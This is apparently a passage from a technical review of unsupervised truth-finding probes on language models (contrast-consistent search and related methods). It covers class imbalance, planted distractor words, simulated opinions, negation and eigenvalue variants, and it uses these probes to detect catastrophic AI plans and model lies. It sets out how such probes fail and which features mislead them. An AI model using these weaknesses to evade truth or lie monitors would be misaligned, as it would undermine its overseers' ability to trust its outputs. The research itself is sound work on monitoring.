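Imbalance also makes the truth direction harder to find. Burns and colleagues tested a simpler alternative to contrast-consistent search, which takes the direction along which the differences x̃⁺ − x̃⁻ vary most (their first principal component). In a set with 90% yes-questions, the variance along the truth direction is only 36% of its balanced value. A competing feature that splits the pairs evenly keeps its full variance, so the method picks that feature instead if it is more than 0.6 times as strong as truth, since 0.6² is 0.36. With 99% yes-questions, the feature needs only a fifth of truth's strength.

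CCS is a different method, but its confidence loss also biases probes towards high-variance directions. Schouten and Bloem (2025) found this in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by training probes with each loss separately. On film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

### Why centring cannot simply be dropped

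Without centring, the easiest direction to find would be the one that encodes whether the last word is yes or no. A probe that calls every yes-version true and every no-version false is perfectly consistent and can be arbitrarily confident, so its consistency and confidence losses are both close to zero. This probe answers yes to every question, whatever the question is about. If yes is the correct answer to 90% of the questions, its accuracy would be 90%, compared with 69% for the centred probe.

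Nor can one subtract only the effect of the word. Before centring, the average difference between yes-versions and no-versions along the truth direction is

(a − c) + 2(2p − 1)

The data give this sum but not its two parts. An average difference of 1.6 could mean that the word contributes nothing and 90% of the answers are yes, that the word contributes all 1.6 and the answers are balanced, or that the word contributes 3.2 and only 10% of the answers are yes. Averages alone can't distinguish these cases. Centring resolves the ambiguity by assuming that the answers are balanced.

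In the extreme case, every answer is yes. All yes-versions are then true and all no-versions false, so centring the two groups separately gives true and false statements the same average. Linear probes rely heavily on the difference between these averages. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy when the direction between the averages was projected out. Separate centring is a weaker operation than projecting out a whole direction, and the discussion below the post mentions datasets on which a linear classifier still works even after the projection. This can happen because a few outliers can determine an average without affecting where most of the points lie.

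### Experiments with unequal answers

Angsten and Hays tested the effect on some of the original models and datasets. They undersampled one answer to reach a chosen ratio, then ran CCS. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the model must classify as positive or negative, accuracy and AUROC both fell as the imbalance grew, and the drop became considerable at 20/80. On RTE, where the question is whether one sentence implies another, the drop was milder and became considerable at 10/90. Angsten and Hays were surprised by how robust CCS was on some datasets, but judged the harm large enough to seriously hamper its use.

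The fall in AUROC is the more informative result, because it means that CCS was also finding worse directions. Undersampling might explain part of the fall, because it can shrink the training set. Going from 300 examples of each answer to 300 of one and 33 of the other removes almost half of the examples. The smaller training set is probably a minor factor, since Burns and colleagues found that CCS often does well with very few pairs.

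The derivation implies that imbalance should reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others, even with the right direction. At 20/80, accuracy falls from 98% to 83% with the noise used in the table. With half as much noise, it falls only from nearly 100% to 96%, because the truth signal is strong enough to withstand the imbalance. With four times as much, it falls from 69% to 62%, a smaller drop because accuracy was already low. It is not known which of these explanations, if either, accounts for the milder effect on RTE.

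Angsten and Hays give a safety example in which extreme imbalance would be normal. Each plan that an AI system proposes is checked with the question "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?", and one hopes that the answer is nearly always no. Suppose that 10 plans in 1,000 are catastrophic and that CCS finds the truth direction, with noise as in the table. The probe would flag all 10, along with about 480 of the 990 harmless plans, so only 2% of the flagged plans would be catastrophic. Its ranking of the plans would still be excellent, so it could help a person with time to read the highest-scoring ones. But at this ratio, the variance due to truth is only 4% of what it would be with balanced classes, and CCS may well find another feature instead.

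In a newer test, reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) got a result that the simple derivation does not predict. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for model-written solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, varying the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. They used AUROC to measure how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a held-out set.

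As Canavan and colleagues expected, CCS and the principal-component method did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions. When trained only on incorrect solutions, the probes did as well as or better than when trained on a balanced set. This surprised the researchers, because centring should remove the average truth signal in both cases.

In the derivation, p and 1 − p are interchangeable, so it can't produce such an asymmetry. But it assumes that every false statement is equally false to the model. One untested explanation is that wrong solutions vary much more than correct ones in how wrong they look to the model. Some contain an absurd step, while the model couldn't tell others from correct solutions. Centring removes only the average of a set, so this variation would remain and could still reveal the truth direction. If correct solutions all look about equally right,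 training on them alone would leave little variation to reveal that direction.

AUROC does not depend on the classification threshold, so a probe trained only on incorrect solutions could rank the test solutions well and still misclassify most of them at a threshold of zero.

The second task of Canavan and colleagues is closer to the anomaly-detection example. The model is given ten bash commands (typed instructions to a computer) and must classify the sequence as suspicious or not. The malicious sequences download and run a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the only method to exceed an AUROC of 0.75 was a probe that didn't learn from them. It was trained with labels on an unrelated, easy task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. This probe reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 if its training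 set was balanced.

A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences, but none in the malicious ones. If the test set has the same proportions, a detector of the weaker model's style would reach an AUROC of 0.79 without recognising any malware, so 0.79 is the baseline for these scores. It is not known whether a probe used this cue, but a score of 0.75 is not good evidence that it had learned what a malicious command is.

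### Whether imbalance explains poor results on autoregressive models

CCS worked much worse on some models than on others, and a reader commenting on the study by Angsten and Hays asked whether imbalance might be the reason. The weak results came from autoregressive models, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. On one of these, GPT-J, CCS reached 61.7%, while a supervised probe reached 78.1%. Fry and colleagues later got 55.1% with CCS on the similar GPT-Neo, slightly below the 56.0% of random probes.

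Someone in the thread replied that imbalance was probably not the cause, since the papers in question seemed to have used a 50/50 split. This is right for the GPT-J result at least, because Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. The person replying suggested instead that truth might not be the most salient difference between the two versions. For example, given the review "This movie makes a great doorstop", a model might mainly represent that the answer "positive" matches the word "great", and CCS could find that match instead of the truth. They did not explain why this should affect autoregressive models in particular.

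Later results support the reply. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on a middle layer of the autoregressive Llama-2-7b and got 99% on statements about cities, 87% on film reviews and 54% on RTE. CCS can therefore work almost perfectly on an autoregressive model, but its results vary greatly between datasets.

The choice of layer and token also seems to matter. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that when a distracting phrase followed the answer, CCS on GPT-J did much better in earlier layers than in the last one. It offers the speculative explanation that the final activation of a model like GPT-J should mostly contain what the model needs to predict the next token, which may not include the truth of the preceding sentence.

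### Possible repairs

The threshold can sometimes be recovered from the distribution of scores, but only if the probe has found the right direction. The scores of the two groups of questions stay 4 apart however skewed the set is, so one could fit two clusters of unequal size and put the threshold between them. Their relative sizes would give an estimate of p. The smaller cluster, further from zero, would contain the questions with the rarer answer, so knowing which answer is rarer would also settle the sign. The method needs enough of these questions to form a visible cluster. This reasoning is based on the derivation and has not been tested on CCS.

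Canavan and colleagues suggest resampling the training set using rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model itself when prompted. They did not test this, and they warn that features other than truth could mislead the classifier. Even an unbiased classifier would have to be very accurate to balance the set. Suppose that the correct answer to 90% of the questions is yes, and that the classifier is right 80% of the time on both yes-questions and no-questions. Sampling equal numbers of the questions it labels "yes" and "no" only lowers the share of yes-questions to 83%, because most of those it labels "no" are mislabelled yes-questions. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would lower the share to 66%, but CCS might be unnecessary with a classifier that accurate.

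Another option is to ask each question together with its negation, such as "Is a cat a mammal?" and "Is it false that a cat is a mammal?" The correct answers to each pair are opposite, so exactly half of all the correct answers are yes, and all separations return to 2. This doesn't require knowing which half are yes.

This introduces polarity as a new confound. If 90% of the original answers are yes, then "yes" is right for 90% of the affirmative questions and 10% of the negated ones. A probe that always answers yes to affirmative questions and no to negated ones would be consistent, confident and 90% accurate. Suppose the model represents this match between answer and polarity as strongly as it represents truth, in a perpendicular direction. The direction of highest variance then lies midway between the two. The two signals add up when the original answer is yes and cancel when it is no,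 so without noise, a probe along this direction would get all the common cases right and perform at chance on the rare ones, yet still be 95% accurate overall.

Centring the affirmative and negated questions separately would remove the new feature, but each group would again be split 90 to 10, and the original problem would return. For the same reason, balance should matter within every cluster in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which sorts the pairs into clusters and normalises each one separately to suppress distracting features.

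Comparisons avoid negation. One could ask whether the first of two plans is more dangerous than the second and randomize their order, so that the answer is yes half the time. This is also untested as a fix for imbalance, and it ranks the plans without judging whether each one is dangerous. Another weakness appears when dangerous plans are rare. If 1% of plans are dangerous, about 98% of random pairs contain two harmless ones, and the model may not clearly represent which is worse.

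A less obvious possibility is to use two sets of questions with different balances. *Clustering Unclustered Data* (2013) considers two unlabelled samples that differ only in their class proportions, and shows that one can separate the classes without labels, though not tell which class is which. Applied to CCS, the idea would be to compute the average uncentred difference between yes-versions and no-versions in each set, and then subtract one result from the other. The effect of the word cancels, leaving

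4(p₁ − p₂)

along the truth direction, where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of yes-questions. With shares of 90% and 60%, that is 1.2. The experimenter needs to know only that the shares differ, and knowing which is larger gives the sign. The hard part is finding two sets that differ in nothing else, because any difference in topic or style that changes how the model represents "yes" and "no" would end up in the estimated direction too.

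Another option, and the one with the most evidence behind it, is to train on other questions, where balance is easy to arrange. Burns and colleagues found that CCS probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The probe trained on number comparisons did best on the skewed bash data with the larger model. But Burns and colleagues centred each dataset on its own averages in their transfer tests. On a skewed target set, that would misplace the threshold again, even if the probe's direction were perfect.

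## Unsupervised probes that find a feature other than truth

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) can fail even when exactly half of the answers are yes in every topic, because truth is not the only feature that differs between the two versions of a question. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to differ this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS losses perfectly. In experiments, their probes classified texts by a planted word or a fictional character's opinion.

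### A perfect score for an arbitrary property

Take any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning an animal, and build a probe as follows:

1. For each question that mentions an animal, give the yes-version a probability of 1 and the no-version a probability of 0.
2. For every other question, give the yes-version 0 and the no-version 1.

The two probabilities always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The probe outputs yes for exactly the questions that mention an animal. The same construction works for any other assignment of yes and no to the questions, and a set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such assignments.

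A second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. It shows that such a probe can be changed to give any chosen answers without changing its total loss, provided the confidence loss is symmetric. Farquhar and colleagues used a symmetric confidence loss in all their experiments. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the construction replaces q⁺ with 1 − q⁺ and q⁻ with 1 − q⁻. The consistency loss is the square of q⁺ + q⁻ − 1, so it stays the same when the replacement changes the sign of that sum. The confidence loss has to be symmetric because the original version rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1. For example, a probe forced to give every text the same probability would do best at 0.4 with the original loss, but equally well at 0.4 and 0.6 with a symmetric one.

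Neither theorem shows that training will find such a probe. The theorems allow the probe to be any function, while a CCS probe is usually linear and can only use directions that exist in the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues state this explicitly, and argue that the loss gives no reason to expect the probe to find truth, so what it finds depends on things like the prompt, the model and the optimiser.

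A linear probe can pick up an irrelevant property, such as whether a question mentions an animal, only if the model has a direction that combines the property with the last word (an exclusive-or feature). "Animal, yes" and "no animal, no" would lie at one end of this direction. A direction for animals alone isn't enough, because both versions of a question mention the animal and comparing them cancels it out. The truth of an answer about a film review has the same exclusive-or form, since "positive" is right for a good review and "negative" for a bad one.

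Suppose the yes-version minus the no-version along some direction is 3 for questions about animals and −1 for the rest, with equal numbers of each. Centring subtracts the average difference of 1, leaving +2 and −2. Truth produces the same differences in a balanced set, so the CCS losses can't distinguish the two features.

### Planted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and on two versions of the smaller T5-11B. They balanced the datasets and ran each method with 50 random seeds. In the first experiment, the model read film reviews from IMDB, each followed by the answer "positive" or "negative". The researchers then added the word "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half.

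The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra word, but their accuracy fell to 50% when it was added. The principal-component method and k-means, which sorts the differences between versions into two clusters, separated banana from shed instead. Although the CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights, a substantial number detected the planted word with 100% accuracy and the others did not.

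The next experiment introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly, this time without the split among CCS probes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could give the same answers just by detecting whether the word in her opinion matches the last word of the text, so the result doesn't show that the probes had found the model's representation of Alice's beliefs.

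Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Farquhar and colleagues report its accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence because a probe can fit almost any labels it is trained on. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* and provide better evidence because they used a separate test set. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy with planted words and 85% with Alice's opinion, against 53% and 56% for CCS. The review's sentiment was still easy to read from the activations, but CCS missed it.

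A planted word can do this much damage even when it is uncorrelated with truth, because the principal-component method picks the direction that separates the pairs most. If truth separates the pairs by ±2, a planted word that separates them by ±2.2 along a perpendicular direction lowers the accuracy on truth to 50%, while one at ±1.8 doesn't lower it. Checking the base rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the answers are balanced in both the banana and shed groups.

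The other results also fit this explanation. On DBpedia, where the task is to identify a text's topic, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the planted word, and the principal-component method still found the correct choice. The version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the planted words, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion five times instead of once to get a clear effect.

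In a subtler experiment, the prompt showed Alice choosing the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism, but didn't give her opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, while doing relatively well on other topics. The other unsupervised methods still answered correctly for companies.

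This last result may not generalize, since Laurito and colleagues couldn't replicate it on three smaller models. Mistral-7B's own answers about companies fell from 96% to 39% accuracy under the biased prompt, yet most CCS probes stayed accurate and none tracked Alice's answers. Laurito and colleagues think a model of this size probably doesn't represent her attitude saliently enough to mislead a probe.

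### Features that occur naturally

Canavan and colleagues also tested features that, unlike an added "Banana", occur naturally in real data. One of their datasets contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with truth uncorrelated with political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's leaning better than its correctness. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components.

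Canavan and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked which was more correct. Adding a remark that a professor agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers attribute these differences to how salient each feature is, which is plausible, but they infer salience from the drop in accuracy and don't measure it separately.

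Even the wording of an ordinary prompt can affect how well unsupervised probes perform. Farquhar and colleagues tested three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One was plain, one described a Professor Smith with instructions to read questions literally and avoid myths, and one gave the same instructions without the professor. Both longer prompts improved the probes on Chinchilla, but the differences were less consistent on other models.

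Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous and the results on it too noisy, so they repeated the test on CommonClaim. Supervised logistic regression scored 81% with all three prompts, while CCS ranged from 66% to 76%. They interpret this variation as a difference in the quality of the knowledge that each prompt evokes. The constant logistic regression score suggests a simpler explanation, that truth was equally readable with every prompt and the prompt changed how much it stood out. Under either explanation, someone without labels has no principled way to choose the prompt.

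### Centring within clusters

In the example with animals, centring the two groups of questions separately would turn the differences of 3 and −1 into 0, and the irrelevant feature would vanish. But this requires knowing which property to group by. Laurito and colleagues let a clustering algorithm look for it:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. One version is true and the other false, so their truth signals should cancel, while whatever the two versions share remains.
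2. Cluster these averages. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, centre the yes-versions and the no-versions separately and rescale them to unit variance.
4. Train CCS or the principal-component method on the result.

The table gives accuracies on Mistral-7B, in per cent, with ordinary centring first and clustered centring second.

| Test | CCS | Principal component | Logistic regression |
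|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with planted words | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Film reviews with Alice's opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, literal instructions | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

When the distraction is a planted word, clustering closes more than half of the gap to logistic regression. When the distraction is Alice's opinion, clustering makes CCS much more resistant to it but hardly affects the principal-component method. Clustering doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of prompt, as expected, since every text in a set has the same prompt.

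Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable gain from clustering when the distraction was the professor's answer to a mathematics problem, possibly because the professor names a different number each time, while Alice's opinion is always one of two words, which could form two distinct clusters. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

More fundamentally, clustering can only remove features that show up in the average of a pair. If a feature takes opposite values in the two versions, it cancels from the average just as truth does, so the clustering can't detect it and the probe may still find it. "Alice would agree with this" could be such a feature, if the model represents her beliefs the way it represents its own. Laurito and colleagues say that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

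Clustering could also remove information about truth. A good film review is good in both versions, so the average of the two may contain its sentiment. If the algorithm sorted the reviews by sentiment, all "positive" versions in one cluster would be true and all "negative" ones false. Centring would then erase the difference, as it does in a set where every answer is yes. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the averages contain no information about knowledge. Their results on film reviews suggest that this assumption holds well enough there, but it might not hold for a model or layer where sentiment is the most prominent feature of a review.

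### How the confidence loss favours salience

If the two versions of each question score +2 and −2 along one direction, and +0.5 and −0.5 along another, the consistency loss is zero for both directions, but the confidence loss is 0.014 for the first and 0.14 for the second. A probe can shrink the confidence loss along either direction by using larger weights, which is why the theorems show no difference between them at the optimum. During training, though, the first direction, which is more salient, reduces the loss sooner.

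On five datasets where CCS works well, Schouten and Bloem also got more accurate probes with only the confidence loss (average accuracies between 81% and 100%) than with only the consistency loss (between 60% and 70%). Even when they fixed the length of θ and removed directions in which the data don't vary, to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, the consistency loss alone gave only 58% to 77%. So besides preventing that output, the confidence loss must help to choose the probe's direction.

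This would explain Farquhar and colleagues' finding that CCS and the principal-component method agree more often than their accuracies predict. But the consistency loss is still useful. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, the principal-component method scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored above 90%. The principal-component method had probably found a direction with high variance that didn't reliably flip between the two versions. The consistency loss penalises such a direction, but not a planted feature that does flip.

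### CCS as an eigenvalue problem

Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for consistency relative to variance. Let a = θ·x̃⁺ and b = θ·x̃⁻ be the centred scores of the two versions. If the feature flips, a + b is close to zero, but it is also close to zero along any direction in which the activations barely vary. They therefore compare the variance of the sums with the variance of the individual scores:

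Σ(a + b)² − Σ(a² + b²) = 2Σab

The best direction makes this expression as negative as possible. A pair scoring +2 and −2 contributes −8, a pair scoring +0.5 and −0.5 contributes −0.5, and a pair scoring +2 twice contributes +8. Since the expression is quadratic in θ, the best direction of unit length is an eigenvector of a matrix computed from the data. The calculation needs no random starting point, and it also returns a series of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the pairs flip along it.

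This difference still rewards salience, as the −8 and −0.5 show. Schouten and Bloem also tried the ratio Σ(a + b)² / Σ(a² + b²), which is 0 for perfect opposites of any size, 1 for unrelated scores and 2 for identical ones. The table compares the accuracy (%) of both versions with that of 30 runs of CCS.

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Principal component | Difference | Ratio |
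|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, answer | 99, 99, 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
| Film reviews, answer | 86, 87, 88 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank, full stop | 48, 93, 94 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

On SNLI, which like RTE tests whether one sentence follows from another, a single run of CCS could score anywhere from 49% to 90%. The eigenvalue methods give the same result on every run, but they still fail on the datasets where CCS usually fails.

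The eigenvalues help explain CCS's failures. On a set of Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in one main feature. On SNLI the eigenvalues are more evenly spread, and Schouten and Bloem consistently found a similarly even spread where CCS was unreliable.

On COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, two eigenvalues stand out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it tracked how unpleasant the outcome was. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option in which the guests went hungry was at one end and the option in which they were gracious was at the other. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. The model therefore represented some information about the right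 answer, but the options also differed in pleasantness, which was more salient than plausibility.

Eigenvalues indicate how many features flip within the pairs, but not what those features are. A single large eigenvalue could correspond to Alice's opinion rather than to truth. Schouten and Bloem also needed labels to discover that COPA's second direction tracked the right answer.

### The case for doing without labels

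Unsupervised probes can easily find a feature other than truth, but Burns and colleagues argue for using them because human labels contain errors. A probe trained on labels from people who share a misconception may learn to predict what people believe, and it would still score very well on similar labels. An unsupervised probe has no labels to copy errors from. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the critical results, Varma (2024) makes the related point that labels are missing for the cases where the risk is highest.

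Some evidence supports this hope. Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before each prompt to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they prompted it directly, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The test was fairly mild, since most of their models weren't misled by the prefix.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a label-free method that doesn't use probes. One test was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, a task at which language models are far better than people. Prompting with weak human labels failed to bring out the models' full ability. In another test, where the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, the label-free method did no better than chance because, like CCS, it depends on the desired distinction already being salient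 to the model.

One could also use an unsupervised method to find several candidate directions, then use a few labels to choose between them. Burns argued in 2022 that few features would resemble truth closely enough to need checking. Suppose there are ten candidates, one 95% accurate and nine unrelated to truth. Twenty easy questions with known answers would usually be enough to identify the accurate one. It would classify at least 17 correctly about 98% of the time, and there is only about a 2% chance that any of the other nine would reach 17, even if their answers can be reversed.

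Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model can better predict what people write if it represents the beliefs of many people and groups. The model's own knowledge and the beliefs of a well-informed person it simulates also give the same answers to easy questions, so those questions can't be used to tell the two apart. They differ only where that person is wrong, and the human labels may well be wrong there too.

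## Negated statements

A supervised probe trained on correct labels can still learn something other than truth. An affirmative sentence such as "The city of Baghdad is in Iraq" is true exactly when the city and the country belong together, which is a simpler property than truth. Inserting "not" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves this property unchanged. Training only on affirmative sentences therefore can't separate the two properties, but testing the probe on negated sentences shows which one it uses.

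### Accuracies below chance

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on probes like those of Azaria and Mitchell, small neural networks with three hidden layers. The probes read activations from three late layers of LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. They were trained on statements from Azaria and Mitchell's datasets on animals, capitals, cities, companies, elements, inventions and scientific facts. For the test, Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the scientific facts and company statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies in per cent.

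| Test set | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | All affirmative, plus negated companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
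| Negated companies | All affirmative, plus negated facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements are true, yet five of the six accuracies after training only on affirmative statements are below 50%. A misplaced threshold can't cause this, because if true statements tend to score higher than false ones, every threshold gives at least 50% on a balanced set. An accuracy of 37% means that the probe tends to score false negated statements higher than true ones.

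Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature, one that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in even slightly more general settings. Their candidates include "true and commonly believed" and "true and contains no negation". The second doesn't fit their results, because a probe that labelled every negated sentence false would score 50%. The feature's correlation with truth has to reverse when "not" appears.

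The reversal is only partial, though. The probe gets 82% on the affirmative facts, so if it ignored "not" altogether, it would get about 18% on the negated ones, but it gets 37%. If its score is the sum of a truth signal and a signal that ignores "not", with normally distributed noise and a well-placed threshold, these accuracies imply that the signal ignoring "not" is about twice as strong as the truth signal.

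### Four combinations of country and "not"

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of statements that place a city in a country, using cities with more than 500,000 people. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. They then inserted "not" into every sentence to make a second dataset with the same cities and countries but opposite labels. They suggest "close association" as a feature that correlates with truth in the first dataset and with falsehood in the second.

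| Statement | Truth | Association | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baghdad is in Iraq | + | + | + |
| Baghdad is in China | − | − | + |
| Baghdad is not in Iraq | − | + | − |
| Baghdad is not in China | + | − | − |

Truth and association are identical in the two affirmative rows and opposite in the two negated rows, so they are uncorrelated over all four. Text probability follows much the same pattern, tending to be higher for true statements in the affirmative rows and for false statements in the negated rows.

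A little vector arithmetic shows what a probe learns from each half of the table. Suppose that each property adds a fixed vector to the activation where the table has a plus, and subtracts it where the table has a minus. Call the vectors g for truth, a for association and p for polarity. The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements is then

affirmative statements only: t_A = 2(g + a)

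negated statements only: t_N = 2(g − a)

equal numbers of both: 2g

Polarity cancels in all three cases, because true and false statements have the same share of negations. The first two directions are related by

t_A · t_N = 4(|g|² − |a|²)

If the association signal is stronger than the truth signal, this product is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. If the signals are equally strong, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. If the truth signal is stronger, the probe generalises to negated statements, though less well than it would without the association signal.

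Marks and Tegmark found that, in LLaMA-2-13B, the directions separating true from false city statements are opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, roughly perpendicular at layer 12, and aligned in later layers. For comparisons between numbers, the relationship changes between models. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" are opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but aligned in the 70-billion-parameter version.

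The table also explains a failure of contrast-consistent search (CCS). Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The two sentences in each pair have the same association but differ in both truth and polarity. Accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was detecting the word "not". Centring is meant to prevent this by giving both groups the same average, but this probe had a hidden layer, so it could still use differences in the spread or shape of the two groups. That may not be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with a variety of methods.

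### What training on opposites gained

Marks and Tegmark predicted that training on both city datasets would improve generalisation by weakening the influence of association, and generalisation did improve. Most of the improvement came from negated Spanish translations, perhaps only because probes need training examples that contain the word "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither kind contains "not" and both look very different from most of the test sets.

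They also shifted activations along the probe directions and measured how much this changed the model's answers about Spanish translations, using only affirmative test sentences. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treated false statements like true ones, or true ones like false ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements about cities to the probes' training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85 for false statements and from 0.90 to 0.97 for true ones. The effect of the logistic regression direction rose from 0.13 to 0.33 for false statements and from 0.19 to 0.52 for true ones.

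The number comparisons gave the opposite result. Adding "smaller than" statements lowered the effect of the difference-of-means direction in that model from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones, even though the new probes classified translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and didn't explain it. They also couldn't explain why the difference-of-means probe trained on both city datasets was inaccurate in the 70-billion-parameter model. Balancing polarity usually helps, but association is clearly not the only thing that affects these probes' directions.

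### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler generalized this pattern in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In the models they studied, true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace. One dimension is a general truth direction, t_G, along which true statements score higher than false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other is a polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, along which true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. In the notation above, t_G corresponds to g and t_P to a. t_P is distinct from polarity itself, which has its own column in the table.

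According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, the subspace appears in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on it distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It also detected lies a model told in 52 more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. In a discussion of the summary, a reader asked whether t_G might be a combination of features, one of which could reverse in, say, French text. The reply was that nobody can rule this out without testing every possible change of data, but that the direction had still worked on new topics, new sentence types and other final punctuation marks. The objection seems reasonable to me, since the evidence that t_G is general comes only from the particular changes that were tested.

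Two later studies re-tested the account. Vicidomini's *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative facts had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, the sum of t_A and t_N, reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If g and a are perpendicular, this cosine implies that association is about 1.6 times as strong as truth. With equal noise in every direction and equal separation in both polarities, it also predicts an AUROC of 0.19 on negated facts, a weaker reversal than the observed 0.079.

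Vicidomini then looked for the direction along which paired true and false statements differ most, using pairs of both polarities and no polarity labels. This direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and 0.157 with t_G. Like the principal-component method, this search returns whichever signal is stronger. An unsupervised probe on this model would therefore find association even though a good truth direction exists.

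Schouten and Bloem applied their eigenvalue method to layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using all four versions of each city statement. They found three perpendicular directions, which correspond to the three columns of the table. The strongest separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by association, meaning whether the sentence would be true without "not", and the third separated affirmative from negated sentences.

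### How the balance changes with depth

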